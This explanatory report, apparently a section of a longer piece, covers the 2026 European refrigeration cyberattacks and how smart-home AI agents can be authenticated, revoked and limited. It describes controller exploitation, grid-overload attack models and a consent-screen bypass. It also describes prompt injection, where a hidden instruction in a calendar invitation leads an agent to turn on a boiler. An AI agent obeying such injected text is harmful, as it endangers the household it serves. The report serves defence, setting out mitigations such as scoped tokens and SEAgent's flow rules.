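Attackers can also damage the refrigeration equipment itself. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026) describes an attack on an Israeli food factory in which a refrigeration unit failed and released its refrigerant into the air. Those attackers showed considerable understanding of how industrial refrigeration works, whereas Preminger did not think the French attack was sophisticated.

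A milder attack could be more dangerous to customers' health. Staff will throw away food from a freezer at 50°C, but they might sell food from a fridge that warmed to 15°C and cooled again before they arrived. US agencies warned in November of this kind of harm and of attacks that stop staff from seeing current temperatures, according to Help Net Security's *US agencies warn attackers are targeting refrigeration systems that protect food* (2026). Food & Drink Business reports that Claroty had already found flaws in two popular control systems that would let an intruder manipulate the cooling while the screen kept showing normal temperatures.

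### How many stores did the attack hit?

News reports gave figures of 350, more than 400 and 700, mainly because they counted at different times and included different businesses. The first reports gave about 400 stores, with around 300 from the Intermarché and Netto chains and nearly 100 from Coopérative U. *Piratage des réfrigérateurs de supermarchés français* (2026) also gave a total above 400, but included 80 Carrefour stores and some branches of Monoprix and Leclerc. Coopérative U's chief executive said 80 of its stores were involved, and Laurence, in *Cyberattaque des frigos*, put Monoprix at about 30. These figures add up to about 490 (300 + 80 + 30 + 80) before counting any Leclerc stores, so "more than 400" was a minimum.

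By October 14, the Los Angeles Times was reporting about 700 supermarkets. The French government's report of November 9 also gave 700, but as a count of sites. According to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*, most were supermarkets, but the total included small butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories. The lowest figure comes from the Hindustan Times, which gave a range of about 350 to 700 in early November without a source for the 350. The official figure is the best supported, if it is read as 700 sites rather than 700 supermarkets.

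### The November attacks

Three weeks later, on the night of Sunday, November 1, freezers began heating up in other countries. Early reports named six countries, and the count rose to at least 11 besides France, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran rejects France's 'baseless, one-sided accusations' on fridge cyberattack* (2026). Reports came from Sweden, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Ireland, Germany, Italy and Greece, and some British meat companies also had trouble. The attacks hit more than 100 businesses, probably fewer than in October, but across more countries. In Denmark, suppliers stopped the intruders.

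The attackers again used the defrost function, at least in Belgium, where the head of a refrigeration company told reporters that the attackers had switched evaporators to defrost. Cybernews' *Who's behind the wave of refrigerator hacks that hit Europe* reports that someone set a Stockholm store's fridges and freezers to 50°C at about 2 a.m., and staff discovered the change hours later. A Belgian butcher's fridges rose only to 18°C, but that ruined about €15,000 of meat.

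In Athens, a butcher found a refrigeration unit set to 150°C, and a technician took two hours to regain control. The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) reported that the meat survived, but Yeni Şafak's *Cyberattacks on European refrigeration systems threaten food security* reported that the shop lost its stock. If each of the 700 French sites had also needed two hours, the repairs would have taken 1,400 hours of work. A hundred technicians working without travel or breaks would have needed 14 hours, more than twice as long as the French freezers reportedly stayed hot.

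On the same night, attackers set cold stores that the supplier Coolworld ran for the French blood service to more than 110°C. The stores normally keep blood at −30°C. ITPro's *French blood service hit by cyber attack* (2026) reports that an on-call technician noticed the rising temperature in time to prevent any damage. Staff were able to move some of the blood to other cold stores only because the attackers had not disabled them all.

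### France's accusation and Iran's denial

On November 9, France accused Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps of the October attack, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026). The accusation appears in a report from the Cyber Crisis Coordination Centre, where the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI works with the military's cyber command and the intelligence services. The report names a unit called Shahid Kaveh, also known as CyberAv3ngers. French officials also blame the unit for attacks on several small hydroelectric plants, with effects that ANSSI called moderate.

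The report cites traces of Farsi and servers that the attackers had also used to scout other industrial equipment. Ronald and Bairin (2026) reported in *France blames Iran for 'unprecedented' supermarket fridge cyberattack* that prosecutors cited internet addresses that led to devices in Iran. On November 10, Iran's foreign ministry rejected the accusation as "baseless".

An attacker can plant words in another language or route traffic through another country, so those two clues are weak evidence by themselves. Reuse of the same servers and methods across several operations is stronger evidence. Three people told Reuters that Microsoft had also privately linked Iran to the attack at least two weeks before the announcement. But Reuters could not establish exactly how France reached its conclusion. Iran was likely responsible for the October attack, although outsiders can't fully check the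 evidence.

The case for November is weaker because the French report doesn't cover it. The method and the Sunday-night timing were the same, but by then the press had described both in detail, so someone else could have copied them.

Tom's Guide's *Après la cyberattaque des supermarchés, les experts craignent le pire* lists earlier attacks on refrigeration, in 2022, at 16 Russian supermarkets and 40 Israeli stores that used the Danfoss AK-SM 800, one of the models hit in France. In August 2026, refrigerators failed at half a dozen or more shops on US military bases, and Pentagon investigators are treating the failures as a suspected cyberattack.

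### How did the attackers get in?

ANSSI listed compromised controllers from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss and from the American company Copeland and its Dixell brand, in a statement carried by Global Security Mag's *Incident de sécurité ciblant les contrôleurs à distance des installations de réfrigération* (2026). Attention first turned to serious flaws that researchers had already published in equipment from both manufacturers.

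Claroty found a way around the administrator's password on Danfoss controllers. An attacker could calculate a daily access code from the device's date and time, according to Cybernews' *Food safety fears grow as Copeland is named as second fridge supplier*. Some news reports oversimplified this by saying the password was the day's date. CISA's *Danfoss AK-SM 8xxA Series (Update A)* (2025) warned of an authentication bypass in May, and by August Danfoss had released firmware that fixed the flaws Claroty found, according to Cooling Post.

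Copeland had a similar problem in a different product. Awogbemila reports in *Sour Grapes* that the security company Armis found ten flaws in Copeland's E2 and E3 controllers. One was a built-in administrator account on the E3 whose password changed every day in a way an attacker could predict. But the Copeland equipment on ANSSI's list was the XWEB line, not the E3. Refindustry's *Danfoss, Copeland and Trane address controller security vulnerabilities* reports that Claroty had found 23 other flaws in XWEB Pro controllers, including an authentication bypass.

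In the first days after the attack, nobody had evidence that the intruders had used any of these flaws. Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, later told a French Senate committee that the intruders had not used the documented Danfoss vulnerabilities. He blamed basic failures, such as connecting refrigeration equipment directly to the internet and protecting it with weak passwords. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the French fridges had default passwords. Danfoss reported that at least 17 Dutch businesses had the same weakness in November.

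Strubel's conclusions were early, and his statement about known flaws was about Danfoss. It is less clear how the attackers entered the Copeland systems, since Copeland identified a vulnerability in discontinued controllers.

Exposure to the internet probably also explains why France suffered so much. On October 6 and 7, days before the attack, the company IPinfo found 1,331 Danfoss refrigeration dashboards in France that anyone could open in a browser, compared with 1,197 in 72 other countries and territories combined. French operators installed updates about as well as others did (85% of their dashboards ran software with known flaws, compared with 84% elsewhere), but they had more systems online that an attacker could find with a specialized search engine. Many operators disconnected their controllers after the attacks.

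### Why a predictable code works like a shared password

Even though attackers probably didn't use the date-based codes in October, the codes show how hundreds of separately owned machines can end up with the same weakness. Suppose a manufacturer gives every controller the same rule *f* for calculating a service code:

code = *f*(date and time)

An attacker who learns *f* from one controller can calculate the code for any other controller whose date and time they know. Changing the code every day doesn't help, because the attacker can calculate tomorrow's code too. A shopkeeper's strong administrator password doesn't help either, because the code bypasses it. In the reach graph, knowledge of *f* has an edge to every controller of that type that the attacker can connect to.

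A safer design would also give each controller *i* its own secret, *s*ᵢ:

code*ᵢ* = *f*(*s*ᵢ, date and time)

Someone who extracted the secret from one freezer controller could calculate codes only for that controller, as long as the manufacturer kept its list of secrets safe.

A default password has much the same effect as a predictable code. If hundreds of shops never change it, anyone who reads it in a published manual can use it at all of them. A shopkeeper can change a default password, but only the manufacturer can fix a predictable code.

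### What carries over to agent platforms

The intruders in the refrigeration attacks entered separately owned systems that happened to share the same weaknesses. They did not break into an agent platform or take over an agent, and no single token covered all 700 sites. Experts quoted by The Korea Times saw no evidence that AI was involved. The attacks therefore can't show how easily someone could break into an agent platform.

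They do show what can happen once an attacker has control. The controllers carried out the changes because the commands came through the normal settings page. A program made the changes faster than anyone could have reversed them by hand, at an hour when few people were in the shops. An attacker with an agent's token could do the same through any tool that changes temperatures or defrost settings, unless the equipment rejected settings outside a safe range.

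Suppliers also connect otherwise unrelated businesses. Sébastien Abis, a researcher at the French institute IRIS, told Tom's Guide that competing chains may use the same software or maintenance company, so one vulnerability can affect hundreds of independent shops at once. One of the November cases in Germany comes closest to an attack on a shared platform. According to a regional manager quoted by Yeni Şafak, attackers reached CAP supermarkets there by targeting the company that maintained their refrigeration remotely. If such a company gave an agent a token for all its customers' freezers, anyone who stole it wouldn't have to find and enter each shop's system.

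### Could appliances bring down a power grid?

Appliances on the same power grid affect each other, so switching on enough of them at once could cause damage that none of them could cause alone. A freezer failure in one town, by contrast, doesn't warm freezers in another.

A grid must always generate as much electricity as its customers are using. When demand jumps, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its usual 50 or 60 cycles per second. Control systems normally raise the output within seconds. If the frequency falls too far before they can, generators disconnect to avoid damage, and the remaining ones have to carry more of the load.

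*BlackIoT* (2018), by Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and H. Vincent Poor, simulated an attacker switching on many internet-connected, high-power appliances in one area at the same moment. In a small test grid, a 30% rise in demand made all the generators disconnect. The paper estimated that this would take about 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 electric water heaters. Either would add 90 megawatts of demand, at 1 kilowatt per air conditioner and 5 kilowatts per water heater.

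Soltan and colleagues also modeled the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, where a 1% rise in demand was enough to cause a widespread blackout. Overloaded power lines failed and pushed their current onto other lines, until 263 lines had failed and 86% of the demand had lost power. The attack would have required control of about 210,000 air conditioners, a number equal to 1.5% of Polish households.

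Those device counts assume that the appliances are off when the attack begins. An air conditioner that is already running on a hot afternoon can't add new demand, so an attacker would need access to more than 210,000 to switch on that many. The appliances also have to be on the targeted grid, and the predicted outcome depends on how realistically the model represents the grid's protections.

Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick examined those protections in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019), using a model of a large North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points. Simulated attacks could split the grid or trigger load shedding, in which automatic equipment cuts off some customers to keep the rest supplied. But the grid survived a wide variety of attacks without a total blackout. This is the more convincing result for large grids because the model includes the equipment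 designed to stop a cascade.

In *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022), Tohid Shekari, Cardenas and Raheem Beyah found that an attacker who controls appliances could do more damage by also knowing the grid's condition. This attacker switches on appliances where and when the grid is least stable, instead of everywhere at a random time.

All of these results come from simulations. One household's agent would make no difference at this scale, since the home with 30 devices has only one boiler. An attacker would have to break into a company that controls tens of thousands of high-power appliances in one region, or find a flaw in its servers like the one at DJI. Even the DJI devices were scattered across many countries, and most were robot vacuums, which use far less power than water heaters.

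## How should a platform identify an agent and withdraw its access?

If the boiler comes on at 3 a.m., the owner needs to find out who sent the command and block that sender without locking out the rest of the household. Both are hard when the agent uses the owner's login. The hub records every command under the owner's name, and blocking the agent means changing a password that the owner's phone and tablet also use.

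NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warned against this practice in August 2026. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, NIST objected that a shared login makes it hard to tell who took an action, which can become a legal problem as well as a security problem when the action is a payment or involves medical records.

Changing the password may not remove an agent's access. Home Assistant creates a refresh token at each sign-in. When the owner changes the password, it offers to sign out all other sessions, which stay connected if the owner declines, according to Home Assistant's *Authentication*. Deleting a refresh token signs out only one device, so an agent with its own token is much easier to remove.

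If the owner approves Claude's connection while logged in to their own account, Claude gets a separate token but not a separate identity, because it still acts under the owner's account. The owner can avoid this by creating a hub account just for the agent. On Home Assistant, that account needs administrator rights to use the recommended MCP address, but not to use the address that offers only device control.

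### An OAuth login, step by step

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how an agent obtains a token. It belongs to the revision of July 28, 2026, which WorkOS (2026) describes as current as of September. The login uses OAuth with an extra protection called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). It involves the agent's software, the MCP server and an authorization server, which logs the user in and issues tokens. In Home Assistant, the hub does both server jobs, so connecting Claude should go roughly as follows:

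1. Claude's software calls the hub without a token. The hub refuses and replies with the address of a document that names its authorization server.
2. The software looks up the login addresses and checks that the authorization server supports PKCE. If it doesn't, the software must stop.
3. The software identifies itself with a web address where Anthropic publishes a description of it. The hub fetches the description and checks where it may send the user after login.
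4. The software generates a long random string, the verifier, and keeps it secret. It runs the verifier through a one-way function to get the challenge, so challenge = SHA-256(verifier). It then opens the hub's login page in the owner's browser, passing along the challenge and the name of the server it wants to use.
5. The owner logs in and approves the connection. The password goes only to the hub.
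6. The hub sends the browser back to Claude with a short-lived authorization code.
7. Claude's software sends the code and the verifier to the hub. The hub repeats the calculation, and if the result matches the challenge from step 4, it issues an access token and a refresh token.
8. The software attaches the access token to every later call.

PKCE protects the code in step 6. The code passes through the browser, where another program might intercept it. To use the code, that program would also need the verifier, which it can't calculate from the challenge. PKCE gives no protection once the hub has issued the tokens.

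The July revision also requires the agent's software to check which authorization server sent the code, if the reply names the server. Without this check, an attacker who controls one of the agent's authorization servers could trick the software into handing over a code or token issued by another.

Authorization is optional in MCP, which leaves a large gap in these rules. The specification also tells developers not to use this login for a server that runs on the agent's own computer and communicates with it directly. Such a server takes its credentials from the computer's settings instead, which is why many of the unprotected keys that Trail of Bits found were stored there.

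### Why a server must not pass a token on

A token should also work at only one server, a rule called audience restriction. The agent's software specifies the intended server when it requests a token, and the MCP server must reject any token issued for a different one. If an owner connects an agent to the home hub and to a weather service that turns out to be malicious, the weather service can't use the token it receives to access the hub, because the hub will reject a token that was issued for the weather service.

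WorkOS, which sells login services to software companies, reports that developers still widely omit both parts of audience restriction, naming the server a token is meant for and checking that name, although it gives no figures. Audience restriction also does not stop a thief who copies the hub's token from the agent's computer, because the thief can present it to the intended server.

An MCP server often has to call another service to carry out a request. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from forwarding the agent's token to that service. If a server forwarded one token to both a thermostat maker and a lock maker, an intruder at the thermostat maker could copy the token and use it on the locks. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that forwarding can bypass limits such as a cap on the number of requests, and that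 the second service's records may show the wrong sender.

The server must instead get its own token for the second service. This prevents reuse but can hide the person behind the request. The ha-mcp server uses its own Home Assistant credential, as the rule requires, so Home Assistant can't distinguish a guest from the owner.

*Security Best Practices* describes how a server that presents one fixed identity to a device maker can also let an attacker skip the approval screen. The owner approves the server once, and the maker's site stores a cookie in the browser to remember the approval. An attacker then registers a different agent with the server and sends the owner a link. When the owner clicks it, the maker's site receives the same server identity and the cookie, so it skips the approval screen, and the authorization code goes to the attacker. The server can prevent this by asking the owner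 to approve each agent before it contacts the maker.

### Naming both the user and the agent

OAuth has had a way to keep both names since 2020. In token exchange, a program gives an authorization server a token for the user, called the subject, and can add one for the agent, called the actor. The new token can then contain both:

subject = owner, actor = heating agent

In the heating request at the start, Google sends the thermostat maker the same token whether a person tapped a button or Claude made the call. With token exchange, the maker could record that the heating agent acted for the owner. The owner could also stop the agent from making further exchanges while the phone app kept working. Both benefits require the maker to read the actor's name and log it.

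MCP doesn't require any of this. In May, tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) noted that the specification bans token forwarding but leaves developers to work out how a server should act for a user. A request for token exchange was open at the time. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* lists agent identity, delegation and audit among the things still outside the specification after the July revision. Tigera sells security products that could fill such gaps, but the published text supports its point.

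Companies can partly solve this with an optional MCP extension that lets their identity provider decide which applications an agent may reach, using a form of token exchange. Few households run an identity provider, however, and Ganesan points out that the method provides no evidence about the agent's key or the computer the agent runs on.

### Tokens that need a key

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) ties a token to a cryptographic key. The agent's software creates a private key and a matching public key, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With every request, the software signs a short statement that includes the address it is calling and the time. The server receiving the request checks the signature against the fingerprint. Someone who finds the token in an old log can't produce the signature without the private key.

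DPoP helps much less if the private key is in the same folder as the token, because malware can take both. The key is safer in hardware that signs data without releasing the key, such as the Trusted Platform Module in many PCs or the Secure Enclave in Apple devices. Malware on the computer may still be able to use the hardware to sign data, but an attacker can't copy the key and so has to keep working through the owner's machine.

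MCP's main specification still uses bearer tokens, with DPoP as an extension. Home Assistant's *Authentication API* also shows the hub issuing bearer tokens.

### The Agent Authenticator

In November 2026, Ganesan proposed the Agent Authenticator, a design that combines hardware keys, separate agent identity and human approval. It adapts passkeys, which let people log in with a key on their phone or computer instead of a password. Ganesan designed it for coding agents, but it could connect to MCP, among other systems, so a home hub could adopt it too.

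The authenticator is a program that runs outside the agent's control and creates a different hardware key for each service. A key for the home hub would not work with the lock maker's service. The runtime, which is the software that launches the agent, identifies the service from the actual network connection and passes that identity to the authenticator. If injected text sends the agent to a fake hub, the authenticator has no key for that address.

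Before the agent can use a key, the owner signs a mandate with a passkey. The mandate lists the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. For example, it might let an agent set the heating until March but require approval each time the agent opens the garage. The agent can pass part of this authority to another agent only if the mandate allows it, and the second agent can never receive more authority than the first has.

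When the agent asks to open the garage, the owner's phone shows that exact request. Approving it produces a signature valid only for that action. The hub checks the signature, the mandate and a counter that must rise with every request. If the counter fails to rise, someone may have copied the key, so the hub revokes the key. If all three checks pass, the hub issues a short-lived token bound to the agent's key.

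The authenticator also signs a record of each request it approves or refuses. Every record includes a hash of the previous one, a short value that changes if anyone edits the earlier record. Each service the agent contacts receives the latest hash, so an intruder who deletes a record leaves a detectable break. An administrator of the computer could still stop the authenticator, but that would leave a gap in the records.

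Ganesan has not built a full implementation, so there are no measurements of speed, usability or resistance to attack. Ganesan compares the design with five past incidents and concludes that it would have blocked three and contained two, but these are one person's untested judgments. Ganesan also acknowledges that most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature, and that an attacker with administrator rights could defeat the software check proposed instead. For services that don't support the design, the authenticator would keep an ordinary token away from the model, but anyone who stole that token elsewhere could still use it.

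### How long does a stolen token stay useful?

The time during which a thief can use a token is its exposure window. If the token is still valid when the owner discovers the theft, then

exposure window = time to detection + the shorter of (time to revocation, remaining token life)

Both times inside the parentheses start at detection. If the token expires before anyone detects the theft, the window is the time the token had left when it was stolen.

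Home Assistant's access tokens last 30 minutes, and its long-lived tokens last 10 years. The table covers a case in which a thief takes each token when it is new, the owner notices the theft after three days, and canceling the token takes another two hours.

| Stolen token | Window if the owner notices after three days | Window if nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Home Assistant access token | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
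| One-hour access token | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Home Assistant refresh token | 74 hours | No fixed end while someone keeps using it |
| Home Assistant long-lived token | 74 hours | 10 years |

Home Assistant removes refresh tokens that go unused for 90 days, but a thief can avoid that by using the token now and then.

Noticing a theft may take longer than three days. In the Salesloft Drift breach, the intruders began using customers' tokens on August 8, 2025, and Salesloft didn't ask customers to reconnect until August 20. If an owner took 12 days to notice the theft of a ten-year token, cutting the revocation time from two hours to ten minutes would barely reduce how long the thief could use it. An alert when a token is used from a new location would help much more.

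Some systems can detect a copied refresh token by rotating it: each refresh token works only once, and the reply contains its replacement. If a thief and the agent both use the same token, the second attempt fails and can raise an alarm. MCP requires rotation for agent software that has no secret to prove its identity. Home Assistant doesn't use such secrets, yet the refresh reply in its documentation contains a new access token but no new refresh token. This suggests that a copied refresh token would keep working alongside the original.

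Short token lifetimes also fail to protect the platform if a thief can use a short-lived token to create a longer-lived one. Home Assistant's documentation describes a command that creates a long-lived token for the logged-in user. A thief with a 30-minute token could apparently use this command to get a token that lasts for years, and the new token would probably still work after the owner deletes the agent's original login. The owner should therefore also check the list of long-lived tokens.

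A token that expires after an hour also does not prevent physical harm, because a program can send a command to all 30 devices in the example home within seconds. At the rate of the Stryker attack, an intruder could erase about 26,000 devices in one hour. Short-lived tokens are more useful against someone who wants to watch the cameras for weeks or wait until the family goes on holiday.

A revoked token can keep working until it expires, because some servers check only its signature and expiry date and don't check with the issuer that it is still valid. In Home Assistant, revoking a refresh token immediately ends every access token it has granted. But the hub gives the same "success" reply whether or not the revocation worked, so a program that revokes a token should try using it afterward to make sure.

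Canceling individual tokens does not stop someone who has stolen a platform's signing key, because the thief can use it to issue new tokens. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign intruders used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. On an agent platform, a thief with the signing key could reach every customer's devices. The guidance, which NIST and CISA completed in September 2026, covers signing key protection, token lifetimes, revocation and the reuse of stolen tokens. It makes cloud providers responsible for protecting the keys and customers responsible for reviewing permissions. In a home, the owner has to do the review that a company can assign to its security staff.

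### Work at NIST and the IETF

NIST began asking for views on agent identity in February 2026 and received more than 600 responses. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) presented the ten resulting principles, which Biometric Update summarizes in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, an agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. A record that the agent can't alter should show what it did.

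The tenets cover consumer services as well as businesses, so they are relevant to home platforms, but they are principles and don't specify how to build anything. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of them. It plans demonstrations and a practical guide, but NCCoE, the NIST center running the project, still lists the draft project description as future work on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

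The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on the protocols. Ganesan's paper lists several drafts:

- AIMS treats agents as a kind of workload, the term for a program that needs its own identity, and combines existing standards to authenticate them. It doesn't tie an agent's key to a device or to a person's passkey.
- The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant is the method behind MCP's extension for company identity providers.
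- AAuth gives each agent its own signing key and has it sign every request.

IETF working groups have adopted the first two drafts. AAuth is an individual submission, which anyone can make, so it has less standing. All three are unfinished. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that, according to Galluzzo of NIST, most respondents prefer extending existing standards to replacing them. That preference would favor the first two drafts, and extending existing standards should also make adoption easier for platforms that already use OAuth.

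### A misled agent still has valid access

A separate account, a hardware key and a token that names both the agent and the owner would not stop the calendar attack. If the agent obeys a hidden instruction to turn on the boiler, it signs the request with the correct key, and the hub accepts the request because it comes from the owner's heating agent.

Ganesan accepts that someone who controls the text an agent reads can still misuse any service the mandate permits. A request for fresh approval could stop the command, but only if the mandate requires one for the boiler and the owner reads it before agreeing. NIST warned in August that people who receive frequent requests may start approving them by reflex. The record would later show which agent turned on the boiler, and the owner could cut off that agent alone, but by then the boiler might have been running for hours.

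## How narrowly can an agent's permissions be drawn?

An agent that obeys a hidden instruction does less harm if it can control only the heating. Limiting a program to the access its task requires is known in security engineering as least privilege. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to agents. It classifies any action outside the smallest set needed to fulfill a request as a privilege escalation, even if the agent's token allows it. "Turn the heating down" requires reading the temperature and changing one thermostat once, so an agent that also opened a window would have exceeded its privilege.

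The smallest set of permissions an agent needs changes with every request, so the owner has to set permissions in advance for the kind of request the agent is meant to handle.

### A policy for a heating agent

An owner can narrow a permission along five dimensions: device, action, value range, time and rate. In the home with 30 devices, the policy for an agent that handles only the heating might look like this:

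| Dimension | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Device | Use the boiler's thermostat |
| Action | Read the temperature and set the target |
| Value range | Choose a target from 16 to 22°C |
| Time | Act between 6 a.m. and 11 p.m., until March 31 |
| Rate | Make at most four changes in any hour |

The hub carries out a command *c* only if it passes every check:

allow(*c*) = device(*c*) AND action(*c*) AND value(*c*) AND time(*c*) AND rate(*c*)

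At 7 p.m. the owner asks for less heat, and the agent lowers the target from 21 to 19°C. The command passes all five checks. A request to unlock the front door fails the device and action checks, whether it came from the owner or from a calendar invitation, so the owner has to unlock the door in the hub's own app.

Suppose an intruder's program sends 60 commands in a minute, alternating the target temperature between 16 and 22°C. If the agent has made no changes in the past hour, the hub carries out the first four and refuses the other 56. If the program instead tries to switch on all 30 devices, the hub refuses every command, because the policy doesn't allow the agent to switch on any device, even the boiler.

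The policy still allows some attacks. A hidden instruction to heat the house to 22°C at noon passes every check. The time rule limits when a command can start but not how long its effect lasts, so a target set at 10:59 p.m. stays in force overnight unless someone changes it.

The policy must also keep the agent from creating automations. Otherwise the agent could store a rule that sets the target temperature to 30°C at 3 a.m., and the hub would run it with the hub's own permissions, outside the agent's permitted hours and range.

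### Why the model can't enforce its own limits

Typing the five rules into the agent's standing instructions would be easier, but then the language model would have to enforce them, and it would read them in the same text as the attacker's calendar title. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model correctly refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, in 100 attempts and about 95% in 300. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may need fewer.

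Engineers cannot prove that a language model will follow a policy in every case. A hub with a maximum setting of 22, by contrast, will reject a request for 30 however persuasive it is. The hub also applies the limit to someone who has copied the agent's token and bypassed the model.

Permissions have to be checked where the command has a clear meaning. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of agents that operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks makes little sense, because the same click can do different things on different pages. Tool calls are clearer, but Google's `run_home_actions` operates every device an agent can control. A rule that allows or forbids the whole tool can't let an agent control the thermostat but not the shutters, so the server has to check the tool's inputs as well.

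According to AI Central's newsletter article *Agents At The Door*, MCP itself doesn't define roles with different permissions. Each server's developers therefore determine what an owner can restrict.

### Home Assistant's settings

According to Home Assistant's guide, an agent that connects through an administrator's account gets every set of Home Assistant's tools by default, including sets that integrations add later. The agent's access can therefore grow when the owner installs an integration that has nothing to do with the agent.

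To limit an agent to the heating, an owner has to turn off the option that exposes all tools, select only Device control, drop the administrator requirement and log the agent in through an ordinary account. Device control then covers only the devices the owner has exposed to Home Assistant's voice assistant, so an owner who exposes a lock to operate it by voice also exposes it to the agent.

Home Assistant has a read-only option that limits its main address to tools marked as not changing anything. The option is off by default. The separate addresses for each set of tools are never read-only, so an agent given the Device control address can operate devices even when the option is on.

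The read-only option also seems to restrict the address rather than the token. A thief who copied a read-only agent's token could probably send it to the Device control address and operate every exposed device. If the token came from an administrator's account, it would probably also work at the addresses for the more powerful tools. Giving the agent an ordinary account is therefore a more dependable limit than the read-only option.

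Owners who set up the integration before these options existed keep their old selection of tools after an update, so two owners running the same version may have given their agents very different access without changing any settings.

### Google Home's settings

Google sets the most important limit itself. According to AI Central, Home MCP does not let agents unlock doors, whatever other permissions the owner has granted. The same article reports that an agent needs separate authorization from a household manager to use the names that Nest cameras attach to familiar faces.

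When Google barred Gemini from some actions on security devices in 2024, it had Gemini give the user a link to the Google Home app instead, according to the documentation that Willison quoted. The user could still operate the device directly in the app.

Digital Trends advises owners to grant permissions one at a time. That may be difficult because, according to Constantin, a connected agent can access every device and its history.

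Google offers finer control over ordinary apps. According to Google's *Manage third-party app control of smart home devices*, an owner can grant access by type of device and, for sensitive types such as locks, device by device. If the owner approves a whole type, the app also gets access to any device of that type that the household adds later. If the owner excludes even one lock, however, the owner has to approve each new lock. The page doesn't mention agents, so it is unclear whether Home MCP offers the same choices.

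According to the page, when someone removes an app's access, the automations it created no longer run as expected. If Google treats agents the same way, disconnecting an intruding agent would disable the rules it had stored. But when an owner removes an app through the Google Account page, only their own connection ends. Anyone else in the household who linked the app stays connected until the owner removes them in the Google Home app.

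### One token for each agent

Advanced Token Management (ATM), a community project, adds tokens with narrower permissions to Home Assistant. Its developer describes it in a forum post, *Advanced Token Management (ATM)*, as a response to owners who refuse to give agents a long-lived token.

An ATM token starts with no permissions. The owner then allows or denies read and write access to a type of device, one device, or a single function of a device. Each agent can have its own token, with an expiry date and a limit on how fast it can send requests. ATM also removes references to forbidden devices from its replies, so a heating agent shouldn't learn that the house has cameras. A kill switch disables all tokens at once.

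| Dimension | Home Assistant's MCP server | Google Home MCP | ATM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | All by default; chosen devices under Device control | All, by Constantin's account | Chosen for each token |
| Action | Read-only option, off by default | No unlocking of doors | Read, write or deny |
| Value range | No setting described | No setting reported | No setting described |
| Time | No setting described | No setting reported | Expiry date |
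| Rate | No setting described | No setting reported | Limit for each token |

ATM comes closest to the heating policy, but its developer doesn't describe a way to cap the temperature or set permitted hours. An owner could write a script in the hub that lowers the target temperature by one degree, and give the agent access to the script instead of the thermostat. The owner could also set the script not to run at night.

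A retired software engineer wrote ATM with the help of AI. The forum post describes its features but includes no independent test of them. ATM has a pass-through mode that gives a token full access, and optional tools that can edit automations and restart the system. Because ATM runs inside Home Assistant, a flaw in it or a malicious update could expose the whole home, as with any other trusted integration.

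### A small test of a restricted agent

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, connected an agent to a working Home Assistant system and tried to make it exceed its limits. They wrote the agent's tools by hand and gave the agent a temporary token that an authorized user could revoke at any time. The tools covered devices, integrations and automations but left out the part of Home Assistant that manages the operating system and network.

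The agent turned lights on and off, reported the weather and wrote working automations. When the researchers asked for information from the part it was forbidden to access, it kept trying to get it with the tools it had, but the software blocked it. An owner would want a limit that works even when the agent keeps trying to get past it.

However, the test was informal. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez don't say how many times they tried, and their system mixed a few real devices, such as a light, with simulated ones and had no critical equipment. They also made every attempt through the agent. An intruder with a copy of the token could call the forbidden addresses directly, but they don't report trying that.

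### Rules based on where a command came from

The heating policy can't distinguish the owner's request for 22°C from a stranger's. Ji and colleagues address this with SEAgent, which tracks what information reached the agent before it issued a command. SEAgent uses mandatory access control, in which the system imposes rules that programs cannot change.

SEAgent gives each tool, agent and database fixed labels:

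| Label | Used for | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Tools | Local, external or physical |
| Action | Tools | Read, write or execute |
| Sensitivity | Tools | Low, moderate or high |
| Integrity | Tools, agents and databases | Trusted or unfiltered |
| Privacy | Tools and databases | General or personal |

As the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph of the information flow. If the agent reads the calendar and then calls the boiler, the graph contains the path calendar → agent → boiler. Before the boiler call goes through, SEAgent compares this path with its rules. In plain words, its main rule against prompt injection is:

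refuse tool *B* if information from tool *A* could have influenced the call, *A* returns unfiltered external text, and *B* writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity

A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers returns unfiltered external text, and switching on a boiler is at least moderately sensitive. SEAgent would therefore block an agent that had read the calendar from switching on the boiler, without having to detect whether an invitation contained an instruction.

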